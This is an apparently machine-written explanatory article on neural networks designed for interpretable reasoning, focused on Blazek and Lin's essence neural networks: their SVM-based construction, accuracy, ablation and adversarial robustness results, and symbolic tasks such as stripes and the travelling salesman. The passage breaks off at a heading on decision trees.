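# Neural networks built to simulate reasoning, and what their explanations reveal

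## What it means for a network's steps to be reasoning steps

A neural network that simulates reasoning has internal steps that a person can read as steps of an argument. Ordinary networks turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through very many multiplications and additions, without explaining what any of them mean. Researchers who want a network to simulate reasoning choose its structure so that the values in the middle stand for categories to compare, rules or named operations. The approach gets its best-known title from Blazek and Lin (2021), *Explainable neural networks that simulate reasoning*. Language models do something similar, but looser, when they write a "chain of thought", intermediate reasoning in ordinary words, before an answer.

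In every case, the network's computation is distinct from the readable account of it, and the two don't always match.

### The arithmetic of a network

The basic component is the artificial neuron, or unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and squashes the total into a fixed range. Its output is σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, w·x the sum of each input times its weight, b the bias, and σ the squashing function. A common choice is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to 1 when z is large and positive, close to 0 when z is large and negative, and 0.5 when z is 0. When an input is positive, a positive weight raises the neuron's output and a negative weight lowers it.

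Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Units between the network's input and output are called hidden units.

A network learns its weights from examples instead of having them set by hand. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the procedure that, with refinements, still trains most networks. The weights start out small and random. The network runs on a set of examples, and its error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is the actual output, d is the desired output, and the sum runs over all examples and output units. Working backwards from the last layer, the procedure calculates how much E would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers E. This update, called gradient descent, is Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size.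 The procedure then runs the network with the new weights and repeats the update.

E contains only outputs and doesn't specify what a hidden unit should represent. A hidden unit can therefore represent anything, or nothing that has a name, as long as the outputs are correct. This is why weights learned by gradient descent have no evident meaning.

Sometimes a person can dig the meaning out afterwards. The smallest network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained has six inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output, which should come on when the row of six is its own mirror image. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, one hidden unit had these weights:

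14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

It looks like noise, but inputs at mirrored positions have equal and opposite weights. The row 100001 therefore gives 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, while the row 100010 gives 14.2 + 3.6 = 17.8. The other hidden unit has almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed, so any lopsided row switches on one of the two, and that one suppresses the output. If the row is symmetrical, both stay off and the output's own positive bias turns it on. (Two mismatches can't cancel each other out, because the weights on each side are in the ratio 1:2:4 and every possible half-row gives a different sum.)

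That network has fourteen weights and three biases. Larger networks are much harder to read this way, partly because a concept need not have its own unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. It represented vowels and consonants as two different patterns of activity across all its hidden units, with no single unit for either. One neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to interpret the insides of trained networks, describes them as widespread.

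Neurons can take on several meanings even when a network has room to give each meaning its own neuron, though a shortage of room may sometimes be the cause. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports a small case in which a network had to learn 8 logical clauses and had 16 neurons in its first layer, twice as many as it needed to give each clause its own. Training still settled on overlapping codes. The paper's proposed explanation is that far more overlapping arrangements than non-overlapping ones solve the task, so gradient descent will probably land in an overlapping one. This is a single toy network, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes polysemantic units in models with spare capacity. Networks whose neurons each have one meaning will probably have to be designed that way.

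### Symbols and patterns

An older way to get readable steps is to write them down. A symbolic system stores information as strings of symbols and applies explicit rules to them, such as concluding "P" from "P and Q", whatever P and Q are. Connectionist systems, which include neural networks, store information in the strengths of their connections and process it through graded activity that spreads from unit to unit.

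Advocates of networks object that rules are brittle. If a rule defines a tiger as a large black and orange feline, it fails on an albino tiger, whereas a network copes with noisy input, and even with the loss of some units, by becoming slightly less accurate. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks fail to explain what they called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They argued that a system that builds the meaning of a sentence out of its parts gets both abilities together, but one can train a network to recognise one sentence and not the other.

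The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two good replies. David Chalmers pointed out that the argument proves too much, since the brain is itself a neural network. Others noted that one can write a symbolic program with exactly the same gap. So neither kind of architecture guarantees systematic behaviour, and it depends on what else the designer or the training puts in. The worry does have some evidence behind it. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) trained networks on simple movement commands, and the networks correctly carried out "jump around right", a phrase absent from training, but did very badly on commands longer than the ones they had trained on. (Those were small networks from before the current generation of language models, so this is no guide to what today's systems can do.)

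A network that simulates reasoning should combine the strengths of neural and symbolic systems. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how the wider field of neurosymbolic AI divides the work between a neural part, which generalises from partial and noisy data, and a symbolic part, which reasons over symbols and rules fixed in advance. A network can execute rules, since one can wire it to copy the circuits of a computer. The hard part is building a network that learns from raw data and whose steps still match their description.

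### Built to be read, or explained afterwards

Designers can choose a network's structure so that people can read its steps, which makes it interpretable by design. Or they can train whatever works best and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map over the input or a simpler model that imitates the network.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against the second route. An explanation that matched the original model completely could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

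Even if one model matched another's outputs perfectly, it might compute them differently. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release, using age and criminal history but not race. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so an imitation model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Its explanation for a prediction would then be that the person is black, even though the original model doesn't use race.

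Rudin calls the common belief that readable models are less accurate a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features, and compares two ways of predicting re-arrest. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use, takes more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS found a list of rules that predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives.

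That comparison doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because COMPAS is not a learned model of any kind. Rudin notes that experts designed it and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where the raw input is a grid of pixels, but holds that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. That claim needs separate evidence for each design.

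*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses of "readable" that people often conflate. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has *algorithmic transparency* if we understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it always arrives at a unique solution.

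The mirror network from 1986 is transparent in some of these senses but not others. Anyone can simulate it with a pencil, but its parts make sense only after someone has explained the cancelling weights. Its training is not transparent in Lipton's sense because, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, gradient descent may miss the best solution.

A model's size affects its transparency as much as its type does. Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so naming ten thousand units does not make a network simulatable. Naming them provides decomposability at most, and even that can be fragile. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination seems to have a plain meaning by itself, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

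### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a useful distinction between the faithfulness and plausibility of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a second network could be trained on human-written explanations to produce a sentence for each decision of the first. Its training would reward it for sounding like a person, whether or not the sentence reflected how the first network decided.

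The mirror network gives a smaller example that can be checked by hand. Each of its hidden units adds up all six inputs at once, so it would be false to say, "It compares the outermost pair of inputs, then the next pair, then the innermost, and answers no at the first mismatch." A person would do it that way, and the method gives the right answer for all 64 rows. In the row 100000, the outer pair already differs, so on this account the other inputs no longer matter. But switching on the third input raises the total arriving at the first hidden unit from 14.2 to 21.4. The answer is "no" either way, so someone who watched only the output wouldn't discover that the explanation is false.

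Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They cite attention, a mechanism by which a network weights some words of a text more heavily than others, as a warning. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that interpretation.

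They also think we should ask how faithful an explanation is, on which tasks and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Rudin starts from a similar premise, that explanations leave things out, but concludes that nobody should rely on them when the stakes are high. The graded view is probably more practical for networks built to simulate reasoning, because their designers also describe them in words, and a phrase like "compares two concepts" leaves out most of the arithmetic.

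### Three questions to ask of a readable network

The first question, *faithfulness*, is whether the stated steps produce the answer. The second, *grounding*, is how well a unit's name matches what the unit responds to. The third, *insight*, is whether a person who reads the account can predict the network's behavior better than a person who hasn't read it.

A network that does well on one will not necessarily do well on the others. If we label the mirror network's first hidden unit "more ones on the left", the label fits the row 100000, where the unit comes on. But 010000 also has more ones on the left, and there the unit receives −3.6 and stays off, so the label is wrong. One of the two hidden units still came on and suppressed the output, so the steps are faithful but the grounding is bad. A bad label is harmless in a toy network, but it matters in a car that reports "red light" as its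 reason for braking, because the label is nearly the whole explanation.

The opposite failure is common in post-hoc work: researchers correctly identify a concept in a network, but the network doesn't use it. They often look for concepts by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal values. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, warn that a probe may pick up a mere correlation, and that the network may not use what the probe detects.

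Testing whether an explanation gives insight requires people. In *forward simulation*, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a person sees the input and the explanation but not the model, and tries to predict the model's output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a similar test, a survey with multiple-choice questions on what a given formula would output. Such tests should count correct predictions rather than ask readers whether they feel enlightened, because, as Thompson stresses in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, the sense of having understood something is different from having understood it.

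The false pair-by-pair account of the mirror network would get a perfect score on forward simulation. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a network is as faithful as an account can be, but its usefulness depends on the network's size. It is useful when there are seventeen numbers, but with billions it doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do, which is why people still call networks black boxes even though, as Thompson observes, every parameter can be inspected.

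Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show how badly a test with people can mislead about faithfulness. A system is supposed to highlight the words behind each answer, but it highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, trust those answers more, and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached any of its answers.

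## Essence neural networks: building a network from concepts

The designers of an essence neural network (ENN) first decide what each hidden unit should distinguish, rather than leaving this to gradient descent, and an algorithm then calculates weights that make the unit do so. In *A neural network model of perception and reasoning* (2020), the preprint of their 2021 article, Blazek and Lin describe the algorithm in full and claim that it makes a network "transparent and explainable by construction".

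### Kinds and differences

The name comes from Aristotle, who equated a thing's essence with its definition. A definition gives the thing's *genus*, the wider kind it belongs to, and its *differentiae*, the features that distinguish it from other members of that kind. In his classic example, a human is a rational animal, so the genus is "animal" and the differentia is "rational".

Blazek translates this into neurons in an essay for The Gradient, *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws* (2022). A *concept neuron* separates concept A from everything else, so its output means "like A" or "not like A". A *differentia neuron* separates A from one other concept, B, so its output means "more like A than B" or "more like B than A". The differentia neurons that involve A feed into the concept neuron for A.

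Often no set of features covers every member of a concept. Tadpoles and adult frogs belong to the same species but look very different, and nothing in the shapes of "3" and "9" makes them both numbers. Blazek and Lin therefore divide concepts into subconcepts. In their example, a network sorts produce into fruit and vegetables. Its differentia neurons compare an apple with particular vegetables and feed their outputs to an "apple" neuron, which feeds a "fruit" neuron.

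We can treat any input as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so an image of 28×28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. Blazek and Lin assume that natural concepts are *convex* regions of this space, an idea they borrow from conceptual space theory, a theory of how people represent categories. In a convex region, the straight line between any two points stays inside the region. A flat boundary can separate two convex regions that don't overlap. A single neuron can therefore tell two such concepts apart, because its output σ(w·x + b) is above 0.5 on one side of the flat boundary w·x + b = 0 and below 0.5 on the other.

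The assumption that concepts form convex regions is shaky for images, because the theory is about the space of *relevant* features, while the basic ENN gets raw pixels. For example, the image halfway between a handwritten "1" that leans left and one that leans right is a faint X, so the ones don't form a convex region of pixel space. Subconcepts help because the two slants can go into separate clusters that are each closer to convex, but nothing guarantees that the clusters are compact enough.

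People don't always favour flat boundaries either. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) revisits two concepts that Medin and Schwanenflugel devised in 1981, each with four yes-or-no features. A flat boundary can separate members from non-members for only one of them, and people find the other easier to learn. An ENN could still learn that second concept by splitting it up, but the human result suggests that what is simple for the algorithm may not be natural for a person, which matters if the aim is a network that reasons in human concepts.

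### The algorithm

The basic ENN has an input layer followed by one layer each of differentia, subconcept and concept neurons. Training starts by sorting each class's examples into clusters, each of which is a subconcept. Blazek and Lin use hierarchical clustering, which arranges the examples in a tree by similarity. They cut every class's tree at the same level, chosen to give the total number of clusters they want.

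The algorithm then takes every pair of clusters from different classes, such as one cluster of 3s and one of 8s, and fits a *linear support-vector machine* (SVM) to them. This is a method for finding the best flat boundary between two groups of points. Many boundaries may separate the same two groups, and the SVM picks the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. If we label the points of one group y = +1 and those of the other y = −1, it finds the w and b that

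minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every point x,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector. The gap between the groups is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the smallest weights that satisfy the condition give the widest gap. Only the points at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, affect the result. When the groups overlap, no boundary satisfies the condition for every point, so in practice the SVM lets some points violate it at a cost that the designer sets.

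Blazek and Lin multiply the SVM's weights and bias by a constant and use the results as the weights and bias of a differentia neuron. The constant doesn't move the boundary, but it sets how sharply the neuron's output changes across it. With a very large constant, the neuron outputs 1 on one side, 0 on the other and 0.5 exactly on the boundary.

This produces a lot of neurons. One network for handwritten digits had 60 subconcepts, which would give 1,620 pairs from different classes if each of the ten digits had six. The algorithm therefore prunes the differentia neurons. For each subconcept, it fits a provisional SVM to separate that subconcept from all the other classes, using the outputs of the differentia neurons that involve it as inputs. It repeatedly drops the differentiae with small weights and refits, until the margin has shrunk too far or errors have risen too much. It then removes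 any differentia that no subconcept still uses, which left 394 in the digit network.

The algorithm then refits each subconcept neuron with a new SVM. This time the neuron takes every surviving differentia as input, including those that compare two other clusters.

The algorithm adds concept neurons last, either by fitting one more round of SVMs or by connecting each subconcept directly to its own class. Blazek and Lin may then refine this layer by gradient descent so that its outputs work as probabilities, and they use the same process to set the scaling constant for the subconcept neurons. The algorithm finds clusters and boundaries without gradient descent. However, the description of it as "non-gradient-based" in the abstract of Blazek and Lin's 2021 article doesn't account for the optional refinement, and neither does VentureBeat's report that ENNs don't use gradient descent at all.

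Because the designers know what the subconcept neurons are for, they can also adjust them after training. If two classes get similar probabilities, the network can raise or lower the biases of all the subconcept neurons together until one class is clearly more probable. Blazek and Lin call this deliberation and compare it to slow, careful thinking in people, which overstates the similarity, since only the strictness of the subconcept neurons changes. Deliberation usually improved accuracy when the network had trained on few images.

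### A worked example with stripes

Suppose we want a network that distinguishes horizontal from vertical stripes in 3×3 images. In each training image, one full row or one full column is white (1) and the rest is black (0). There are only six such images, so we can give each its own cluster. That makes three row subconcepts, three column subconcepts and 3 × 3 = 9 differentiae, each comparing one row with one column.

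With one image on each side, the SVM's boundary lies halfway between the two, and its weights are proportional to one image minus the other. For the top row against the left column, they are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Middle** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The corner pixel is part of both stripes, so it cancels out, and the bias is 0. In effect, the neuron counts the white pixels in the top row and subtracts the number in the left column. With a large scaling constant, it outputs 1 if the row has more, 0 if the column has more and 0.5 if they tie.

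Suppose for simplicity that the subconcept neuron for the top row uses only its own three differentiae. If the stripe is in the top row, that row has three white pixels and every column has one, so all three comparisons favor the row and its score is 3. If the stripe is in a column, that column has three white pixels, the top row has one and the other two columns have none, so only two comparisons favor the row and its score is 2. The SVM puts the boundary between these scores, at 2.5. The same is true of every row and column, so a subconcept neuron fires only if all three comparisons favor its row or column.

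We can then try a shape that wasn't in the training set, a horizontal segment of two white pixels at the top left and top middle. The number of white pixels in each row and column is in brackets, and each cell shows whether its row or its column has more.

| | Left column (1) | Middle column (1) | Right column (0) | Row's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row (2)** | row | row | row | 3 |
| **Middle row (0)** | column | column | tie | 0.5 |
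| **Bottom row (0)** | column | column | tie | 0.5 |
| **Column's score** | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

Only the top row fires, so the network outputs "horizontal". A single white pixel in the corner would give the top row and the left column 2.5 each, exactly on the boundary, which seems right because a dot has no orientation.

At 28×28, the same count gives 28 + 28 = 56 subconcepts and 28 × 28 = 784 differentiae. Blazek and Lin trained a network of this size on full-size stripes, and it then classified several kinds of line that were not in its training data.

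The stripe network has one image per cluster, so it compares each new image with individual training images. This resembles an older design, the Voronoi neural network, which draws boundaries around every training point separately and combines them with AND and OR. Blazek and Lin say ENNs differ because clusters let a network learn from groups of examples instead of memorising each one. The stripe network doesn't show that advantage, and testing it requires a larger dataset.

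### Accuracy on images

For each ENN, Blazek and Lin trained an ordinary network of the same size by gradient descent and compared the two networks' errors on images new to both. Most of the tests use MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, 10,000 of them reserved for testing. The other two tasks are telling horizontal rectangles from vertical ones and convex shapes from non-convex ones.

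| Task | Differentiae | Subconcepts | Error, gradient-trained | Error, ENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 201 | 56 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| Convex shapes | 311 | 80 | 7.06% | 6.93% |
| MNIST | 394 | 60 | 1.62% | 2.73% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 127 | 84 | 1.03% | 2.35% |
| MNIST, large convolutional network | 3,167 | 84 | 0.93% | 0.86% |

A convolutional network adds layers before the ones described so far. These slide small filters across the image to detect the same local pattern anywhere. In the ENN version, the algorithm clusters small windows cut from the training images and fits an SVM that separates each cluster's average from the others. That SVM's weights become a filter.

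Blazek and Lin describe ENNs and gradient-trained networks as comparably accurate, which is fair for the convex shapes and the large convolutional network but generous to the ENNs in the other tests. On plain MNIST, the ENN misclassified 273 of the 10,000 test digits, while the gradient-trained network misclassified 162. In the small convolutional version, the ENN made more than twice as many errors. In the large version, it made seven fewer errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

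Training times were also mixed. On plain MNIST, the ENN took 22.5 minutes and the gradient-trained network took 39.8, but the large convolutional ENN took 123.5 minutes, compared with 49.8 for its gradient-trained counterpart. All the experiments ran on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that normally speed up gradient descent.

All these figures come from the preprint. The abstract of the 2021 article by Blazek and Lin repeats the claims about explainability, modularity and robustness but gives no error rates, so the published numbers may differ. The preprint's results also come from one group and cover only small, simple images. There doesn't seem to be an independent replication or a detailed published critique of the method.

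### Deleting neurons

If the subconcept neurons work as described, removing the ones for a particular digit should impair recognition of that digit but not the others. Blazek and Lin tested this on MNIST by deleting neurons from the second layer one at a time and measuring accuracy on each digit as they went. The ENN lost the ability to recognize one digit after another, while the gradient-trained network's losses were haphazard. They found the same difference with the rectangles.

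This test is the preprint's best evidence on faithfulness because it measures the effect of changing the network instead of relying on what the weights look like. The result depends on the order of deletion, though. Blazek and Lin grouped neurons that fired on similar test images and deleted the neurons in a group one after another. If they had picked neurons at random, accuracy on all the digits would probably have declined together in the ENN too. But they used the same rule for both networks, so the contrast still shows that the ENN's second layer is divided by class and the other network's isn't.

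The experiment can't show whether a neuron responds to the particular shape in its cluster. A neuron built from a cluster of slanted 7s might respond to 7s in general, or to some stroke that most 7s share, and deleting it would still reduce accuracy on 7s. Blazek and Lin deleted only subconcept neurons, so the result provides little evidence about the differentiae, where the comparisons take place.

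### Noise and adversarial images

An SVM keeps its boundary as far as it can from the training points, so one might expect an ENN to tolerate small changes to an image. Blazek and Lin measured this by gradually blending test images into other images until the network's answer changed. When the other image came from a different class, the answer changed at about the same distance for both kinds of network. When it was random black and white pixels, the ENN's answer took more blending to change. The ENN also made fewer errors when they added random noise to the test images.

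They then tried adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Their method calculates how the network's error E would change with each pixel, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂E/∂x)

They increased ε until the network misclassified the image. The ENNs tolerated changes several times as large as the gradient-trained networks did. Changes designed to fool the gradient-trained network did not fool the ENN. The difference in tolerance was greater for a larger pair of MNIST networks, with 1,465 differentiae and 150 subconcepts.

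The weakness of this test is that it uses only one simple attack, which calculates its direction once, at the original image, and never corrects it. When many neurons have outputs close to 0 or 1, those outputs barely change with the input, so the initial direction may be a poor guide to the smallest change that would cause a mistake. An attack that recalculates the direction over many small steps might succeed against the ENN with much smaller changes.

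Some evidence suggests that the ENN's directions were informative. On MNIST, the changes designed against the ENN fooled the gradient-trained network more easily than they fooled the ENN. They also tended to darken the areas where the digit's strokes were, which is a sensible way to disguise a digit. So the ENN's greater robustness to this attack was probably real, but we don't know how it would do against a better attack.

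### Is it explainable by construction?

We know why the algorithm created each neuron in an ENN, which isn't true of an ordinary network. The differentia neurons in the first layer are also easier to interpret. Each has positive weights on pixels typical of one cluster and negative weights on pixels typical of the other, so a picture of its weights resembles one shape minus another. Blazek and Lin looked for the neurons in the gradient-trained network that best separated the same clusters, and found little or no intelligible structure in their weights.

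That contrast is weaker for gradient-trained networks in general. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites work on convolutional networks whose early units closely match edge detectors designed by engineers, and whose later units respond to things like wheels and grass. It concludes that such networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. An ordinary network can therefore have readable units, but in the ENN every unit has a stated purpose.

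A neuron can have a purpose without having a name, however. In the fruit and vegetable illustration, the subconcept is "apple", but in a trained ENN it is whatever the clustering produced. People have named only the classes at the top. The rest of an explanation would go something like "closer to this cluster of 3s than to that cluster of 8s". Blazek argues in The Gradient that people can understand a discovered concept as they understand any other, for example from its members, its average or its borderline cases. That's reasonable for digits, where someone might look at a cluster's average and call it "7 with a crossbar". But the name is then the reader's guess about the cluster, and it needs checking like a label on any other hidden unit. The clusters also depend on how many the designer asks for, which fits poorly with the idea that they capture essences.

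The differentiae are further from Aristotle's. His differentia for humans, "rational", is a quality that one can state and then look for in other animals. An ENN's differentia is a list of pixel weights for one pair of clusters. A person may be able to see from a picture of the weights that the distinction depends on whether the left side of an 8 is closed, but the network doesn't contain that description.

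A deeper problem with inferring a neuron's function from its purpose is that the algorithm fits a differentia neuron to two clusters, but the neuron produces an output for every image, including those that belong to neither. The neuron that distinguishes 3s from 8s also produces an output for a 1, and any subconcept neuron can use that output.

The stripe network shows how much this can matter. The simplified version above let the top-row neuron use only its own three comparisons, but the full algorithm allows it all nine. The other two rows lose all six of their comparisons when the top row is the stripe, but win four of them when a column is. That difference is bigger than the top row's own difference between three wins and two, so the SVM uses it. The widest margin gives each of the neuron's own comparisons a weight of +1 and each of the other six a weight of −2.

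For the two-pixel segment, the total is then 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 and the boundary is at −1.5, so the top-row neuron is still the only one that fires. But "the top row fired because it beat every column" no longer fully explains the calculation, since the neuron relies more heavily on how badly the other rows did. At 28×28, the same derivation gives each outside comparison 27 times the weight of each of the neuron's own. Blazek and Lin's pseudocode for their trained stripe network seems to include a correction of this kind, though a misprint makes the line hard to interpret. Their prose description mentions only the pixels in the row or column itself. Someone who relied on that description would predict the network's answers correctly but misunderstand how it computes them, as with the pair-by-pair account of the mirror network.

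Larger ENNs are harder to follow. The large convolutional ENN has 3,167 differentiae because Blazek and Lin didn't prune it, and each of its 84 subconcept neurons can draw on any of them, which makes 266,028 possible connections. Its differentiae also weight the outputs of two layers of filters rather than pixels. *What is Interpretability?* argues that a more complex explanation is still an explanation, though it may be a worse one. The large network is still explainable by that standard, but nobody could simulate it in Lipton's sense.

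In the smaller ENNs, each subconcept neuron relied heavily on a handful of differentiae, so a short list of the strongest comparisons would cover a good part of what it does. But on MNIST, these smaller networks were clearly less accurate than networks trained by gradient descent. The convolutional ENN had an error of 2.35% with 127 differentiae, and it matched gradient descent only with more filters and about 25 times as many differentiae. Rudin's view that a readable model need not be less accurate may still hold for other designs, but in these experiments the MNIST network that matched gradient descent was the hardest to read.

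The preprint does not test whether the explanations help people. A forward simulation would be easy to set up by showing people a digit, the averages of the clusters it most resembles and the strongest few comparisons, and asking them to predict the ENN's answer. The informative cases would be the 273 digits that the plain MNIST network got wrong, because on the others people could do well by recognising the digit themselves.

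## From symbolic firing to computer code

The neurons in a digit-reading ENN give graded outputs, so a full explanation of an answer must include how strongly each comparison came out. In other experiments, Blazek and Lin made the scaling constant so large that every neuron output 1, 0 or, in an exact tie, 0.5. They call this symbolic firing, and it let them rewrite whole networks as short programs.

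### Yes, no or tie

Suppose an input is slightly on the positive side of a neuron's boundary, so that w·x + b = 0.1. If the constant is 2, the neuron outputs σ(0.2), about 0.55. If the constant is 1,000, it outputs σ(100), which is so close to 1 that a computer normally rounds it to 1. With the same constant, an input equally far on the other side gives practically 0, and an input exactly on the boundary gives 0.5, so the output can be read as "yes", "no" or "tie".

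Gradient descent can't easily produce neurons like this. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is almost zero when the output is close to 0 or 1. A slight change in a weight then has almost no effect on the error E, so the error gives almost no indication of which way to move the weight. The ENN algorithm avoids this problem by getting its weights from SVMs.

Blazek and Lin first tried symbolic firing on logic. There are 16 functions that take two true-or-false inputs and give one true-or-false output, such as AND and OR. Each has four possible input pairs, making 64 cases in all. An ENN with four differentiae and four subconcepts learned all 64, and Blazek and Lin redrew it as a circuit with four pairs of switches. An ordinary network of the same size also got every case right, but nobody could read its weights. To get the readable version, Blazek and Lin had to double the scale of the two inputs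 before the clustering gave consistent subconcepts.

This experiment couldn't test generalisation because the 64 cases were all the possible cases. The other three symbolic tasks tested it by giving the networks kinds of input that were absent from the training data.

### Lines, diagonals and boxes

The orientation task used the full-size stripe network, trained on all 56 possible stripes. To test it, Blazek and Lin took boxes of every possible height and width except squares, placed each in up to 50 random positions, and drew either the outline or one of the two diagonals. The right answer is "horizontal" if the box is wider than it is tall.

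| Test images | Error, gradient-trained | Error, ENN |
|---|---|---|
| Straight segments | 7.30% | 0% |
| Diagonal lines | 31.7% | 0% |
| Box outlines | 32.8% | 0% |

Guessing would give an error of about 50%. The gradient-trained network did worst on shapes that were nearly square. Blazek and Lin also tried gradient-trained networks with other layer sizes, up to twice as wide as the ENN's, but none generalised perfectly.

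The ENN succeeds because comparing rows with columns happens to work for diagonals too. A diagonal ten pixels wide and four tall has two or three pixels in each row but only one in each column, so the comparison favors the rows. Plenty of other rules would classify the 56 stripes correctly and fail on diagonals, and nothing in gradient descent prevents a network from learning one of them.

### The travelling salesman

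A travelling salesman has to visit every city on a map by the shortest route. No known method finds the best route quickly on every large map, so people often use rules of thumb. The simplest, the nearest-neighbour rule, is to always go to the closest unvisited city.

Blazek and Lin trained networks to choose a traveling salesman's next city on a ten-city map. The input was the 45 distances between pairs of cities, plus ten numbers that marked the current city. The test maps were squares with sides of length 1, and once the salesman had left a city, the researchers set its distance from every other city to 10. The training set had 90 maps, one for each combination of a current city and a single remaining city. In each map, the remaining city was at distance 0 from the current one and was the correct choice.

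Each training map became its own subconcept, which we can think of as a journey such as "from A to B". There are 3,645 pairs of journeys that end in different cities, but only 405 differentiae survived pruning. The pseudocode that Blazek and Lin give for the network lists two types of comparison, and we can work out how many there are of each:

- The journeys "A to B" and "A to C" have the same current city, so the neuron that separates them only compares distances. It outputs 1 if B is closer to A than C is. Each of the ten starting cities has 36 pairs of destinations, which makes 360 neurons.
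- The journeys "A to B" and "B to A" cover the same distance, so the neuron that separates them only checks which of the two is the current city. There are 45 pairs of cities, which makes 45 neurons.

In the pseudocode, a journey's score is the number of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half. Each journey is in eight distance comparisons and one current-city comparison. On a full map, the journey from the current city to its nearest neighbour wins all nine. A journey between two other cities may win its eight distance comparisons, but it ties on the current city, so it scores 8.5 at most. The journey to the nearest neighbour therefore scores highest, unless two cities are equally close.

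However, a subconcept neuron fires whenever its own score passes a threshold fixed in training, even if another neuron's score is higher, and on a full map several journeys may pass at once. Deliberation solves this problem by shifting the biases of all the subconcept neurons by the same amount. It starts when two of the network's output probabilities are within a factor of 2 of each other (or 10 for the salesman). The network raises the biases if no subconcept neuron has an output above 0.5 and otherwise lowers them. The shift doesn't change the order of the scores, so the last neuron still firing is the one with the highest score.

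The pseudocode only approximates this process. As printed, it moves the threshold in steps of 1, which is too coarse to separate a score of 9 from one of 8.5. On most maps, it would therefore end in a tie that the real network broke.

On 5,000 random maps, the ENN did exactly as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. The gradient-trained network got all the training maps right, but its routes on the test maps were on average 2.04 units longer than the rule's. A round trip through ten random cities averages about 5.2 units in random order and, by a rough estimate, 3.2 units under the nearest-neighbour rule, so the gradient-trained network did about as badly as picking cities at random.

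The scale of the inputs probably explains much of this gap. Distances in the training maps were all either 0 or 10, but unvisited cities on a test map are at most 1.42 apart. A graded neuron trained to distinguish 0 from 10 will give almost the same output for 0.3 as for 0.4. The ENN's weights are so large that even this small difference produces a definite yes or no.

The results also don't show that the ENN discovered how to plan a route. The 90 training maps contain nothing about short routes, and the rule "go to any city closer than 5" fits them as well as the nearest-neighbour rule does. Blazek and Lin say they put the correct city at distance 0 to "teach a generalizable rule", and the neurons compared distances in pairs because that is how differentia neurons work. When the researchers moved 4,000 test maps into the training set, both networks improved only slightly, so the ENN's result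 seems to depend more on well-chosen examples than on an ability to find rules in realistic ones.

### Decision trees

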